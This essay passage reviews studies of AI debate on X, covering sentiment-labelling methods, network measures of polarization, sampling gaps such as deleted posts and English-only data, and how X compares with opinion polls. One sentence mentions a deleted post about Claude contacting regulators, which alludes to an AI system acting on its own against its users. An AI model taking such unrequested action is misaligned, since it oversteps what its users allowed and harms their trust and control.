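The software also makes mistakes. In *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (2025), the researchers disagreed with a commercial tool's sentiment labels for posts on X and had a language model relabel them. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4o mini label tweets as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT, then checked its work by hand. It was right 87 percent of the time. Some correct labels would come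 from luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.78, which implies that about 41 percent of labels would have matched by chance.

To see who listens to whom, researchers draw a network in which each account is a point and each repost or reply is a line. *Asymmetric participation of defenders and critics of vaccines to debates* (2019) used retweets because they usually signal agreement, whereas people often mention an account to attack it. The choice can greatly change the size of the network. In *ChatGPT in education* (2023), the retweet network had 32,806 users and the mention network had 11,478.

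One measure of division, the E/I index, compares the number of links between groups in a network (E) with the number inside them (I). Its usual form is (E − I) / (E + I), so 20 reposts across groups and 80 within them give −0.6. *Quantifying Influencer Effects on Affective Polarization* (Rashid, Melton and colleagues, 2024) combined an E/I measure with sentiment scores to study Twitter arguments about gun control and climate change. But people in separate groups do not necessarily talk differently. *Polarization on social media* found that, in tweets about Covid vaccination, users' distance from each other in such a network was a poor guide to how similar their language was.

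### What the studies of AI posts found

Manikonda and Kambhampati published the first comparison of experts with other people, *Tweeting AI*, in 2017. They collected about 200,000 tweets from February of that year by searching for four hashtags, including #ai and #bigdata. They found 9,851 experts by starting from 100 known ones, looking at whom those people followed, and checking profiles for words such as "researcher". A program then counted emotional words in both groups' tweets.

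Both groups were more positive than negative about AI. Experts used more emotional language of both kinds, scoring 3.25 for positive words and 0.60 for negative ones, against 0.82 and 0.248 for the others. Experts look more positive by the ratio of the two scores, which was about 5.4 for them and 3.3 for the others, although the paper says that they were the more negative group.

The "lay" group was also unrepresentative of the public. Its members tweeted about #bigdata, and the most common occupations in their profiles included manager, entrepreneur, consultant and founder. They tweeted most about how automation would affect the future (37 percent of their AI tweets), while experts tweeted most about how to build AI systems (25 percent). Experts' tweets averaged 3.28 retweets and the lay group's 1.5, though the typical tweet in both groups got none. An earlier version of the paper, also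 called *Tweeting AI* (2017), had reported that experts' tweets spread less than the lay group's.

*Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (Jess and Bayhan, 2024) presents its case study as a contest between Elon Musk and OpenAI, but the tweets it analyzed date from the two weeks before and the two weeks after the pause letter made the news on 28 March 2023. Average daily sentiment stayed between 0.02 and 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the letter made no clear difference to it.

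Two of their examples show why that result is weak evidence of opinion. The tweet with the lowest score warned against malevolent uses of AI, so its author may well have sympathised with the letter. The other tweet reported that Italy had banned ChatGPT over privacy. One sentiment program scored it −0.681 and a second scored it 0.047, but neither score shows whether the author approved of the ban.

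Jess and Bayhan also counted tweets containing "risk", "danger" or "harm". The number jumped on 28 March, largely because people retweeted a few influential accounts, and was back to normal the next day. But they had searched for tweets that combined "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" with terms such as "LLM" (large language model), so they probably missed most of the argument about the letter. They also defined influence loosely. They followed chains of retweets, replies and mentions, so someone who insulted a person who had replied to Musk would count as reached by Musk. By this measure, Musk reached 799 accounts and Sam Altman 708.

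Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in the nine weeks after its release. About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral, 31 percent positive and 18 percent negative. People in jobs that need mathematics were more positive, while people in jobs that need a lot of writing were less positive and joined the discussion later. On 10 December 2022, a user tweeted about publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and drew many angry responses, particularly from writers, editors and art directors.

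The discussion became more critical over the nine weeks, which the researchers attribute to sceptics joining, with little change in early users' views. Suppose 100 enthusiasts tweet first, 60 of them favourably, and 100 sceptics then join, 20 of them favourably. The favourable share falls from 60 to 40 percent although nobody has changed their mind. A fall in that share therefore does not by itself show that people on X have turned against AI. But the researchers' test used each person's average stance, so it shows that latecomers were less positive and cannot rule out that early users also became less positive.

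*How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) covers Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Stanusch and Rogers listed 101 organisations that work on AI and looked for the X accounts of three people at each. About 280 of the posts they collected mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They drew a repost network and closely read the most-liked posts from the leading accounts in each cluster. On LinkedIn, many people portrayed Altman as a visionary hero. People on X were more critical. Some demanded government regulation, and others complained about the dominance of white men or anti-Palestinian bias in the industry. People on both platforms also discussed superintelligence and the far future, which Stanusch and Rogers regard as a way for the industry to steer attention away from present harms.

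Their method favoured managers at English-speaking organisations. It would have missed Beff Jezos and the anonymous leak accounts, which played a large part in that week's argument.

### What the samples leave out

Deleted posts are a particular problem for studies of this debate, because people often delete the post that started a quarrel. Kevin Weil deleted his claim about the Erdős problems, and Sam Bowman deleted his post about Claude contacting regulators. A researcher searching a week later would have found the angry replies to either post but not the post itself. Rauchfleisch's team avoided most of this problem by capturing tweets as they appeared, starting on 7 December 2022. Stanusch and Rogers collected theirs in January 2023, about six weeks after the events.

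Automated accounts could distort the larger samples. Neither the 2017 study nor Rauchfleisch's reports removing them in its description of the data. The risk was lower for Stanusch and Rogers because they started from named people.

Studies of posts about AI also differ in the languages they cover. About a third of the tweets in Rauchfleisch's study were not in English, and the model could label those as well. PsyPost pointed out that a study of 4.2 million tweets about ChatGPT covered only English. Research on posts in China suggests how much English-only studies leave out. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) started from 595,403 posts and found that 62 percent of those about long-term and existential risk were negative, compared with 83 percent of those about misinformation and deepfakes.

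Twitter's decision to end free data access harmed this research the most. Rauchfleisch's collection stops on 1 February 2023, so it misses the pause letter and everything since. Jess and Bayhan say the loss of access limited them to one month of data. Stanusch and Rogers had to copy posts from X's web pages, which breaks its terms of service, and X let them see only a few hundred posts a day from each account.

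None of these AI studies used software trained on party politics, which may work poorly on the AI debate. A program trained on insults between Democrats and Republicans may not classify "decel" as an insult. It may also be designed for only two sides. Rashid's team sorted users into two sides on each issue and excluded the undecided, which does not suit a debate with several camps.

### Has anyone measured polarization between the AI camps?

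No published study appears to have directly measured polarization between the AI camps on X. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) says that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI, and the closest studies each lack something important:

- *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed speakers' arguments and found existential risk the most polarized topic. Of 209 conclusions about it, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. This is a division of opinion among speakers and does not show whether they dislike each other.
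- *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compared safety advocates, accelerationists and critical scholars, using one founding text from each group and no posts.
- *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) found little polarization over AI and many neutral users, but Bluesky attracts a different crowd. Its software also struggled with sarcasm, which is common in arguments about AI.
- Cohen et al. tracked the engagement and sentiment of tweets about AI ethics around ChatGPT's launch, so they studied one side of the quarrel.

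Tyler Johnston's count of attacks on safety advocates in September 2026 also covered one side.

Tools already exist for a proper study of the AI debate. *Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules* (Jess and Bayhan, 2026) labels pairs of tweets about climate change separately for stance, agreement and hostility. Polite disagreement between opposing sides scores 4, and hostile disagreement scores 8. A version for AI would need more than two stances. It would also need to include quote posts, because the comment added to the original post is often an attack in the AI debate. The climate study left quote posts out because the added comment changes the meaning of the original.

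### X and the opinion polls

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. A reader of X could easily think the two groups were about the same size.

One reason X does not fully reflect the public is that most people do not use it. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 21 percent of American adults used X, compared with 71 percent for Facebook. X users tend to be younger than the public. In 2019 they were also more likely than the public to be Democrats, but by 2025 Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to use X.

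Most users also write very little. In 2021 Pew found that the most active quarter of adult American users wrote 97 percent of all tweets by adult Americans. If the pattern still holds, about 5 percent of American adults write nearly all American posts on X, and only some of them post about AI.

A small group can look as large as a big one if its members post more. People who think AI is developing too fast outnumber those who think it is developing too slowly by eight to one, but the two groups would produce the same number of posts if the smaller one posted about AI eight times as often per person. This is plausible because many accelerationists work in technology and talk about AI often, while someone who is uneasy about AI may never post about it.

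Reactions can mislead in a similar way. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) found that Reddit posts opposing data centres drew about 181 comments each, compared with 54 for posts supporting them, but the share of votes that were upvotes did not differ significantly between the two groups. X's ranking formula also promotes posts that people are likely to reply to, so the most heated arguments reach more readers.

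The poll also groups together people who argue with each other on X. An AI ethics researcher and a safety advocate might both say that AI is developing too fast but disagree about whether concern over extinction is a distraction. Other people may give the same answer because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills. The 64 percent therefore agree about the pace of AI, but not necessarily about why it worries them or what the government should do.

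Posts can still reveal opinions that polls miss, because polls record only answers to the questions pollsters ask. Wass et al. (2026), who studied online discussion of AI in health care, argue that their method can pick up opinions absent from traditional media. Axios reported in September 2026 that many of the people making AI news also debate it, and sometimes break it, on X. The site is much more useful for learning what those people are arguing about than for estimating how many Americans agree with them.
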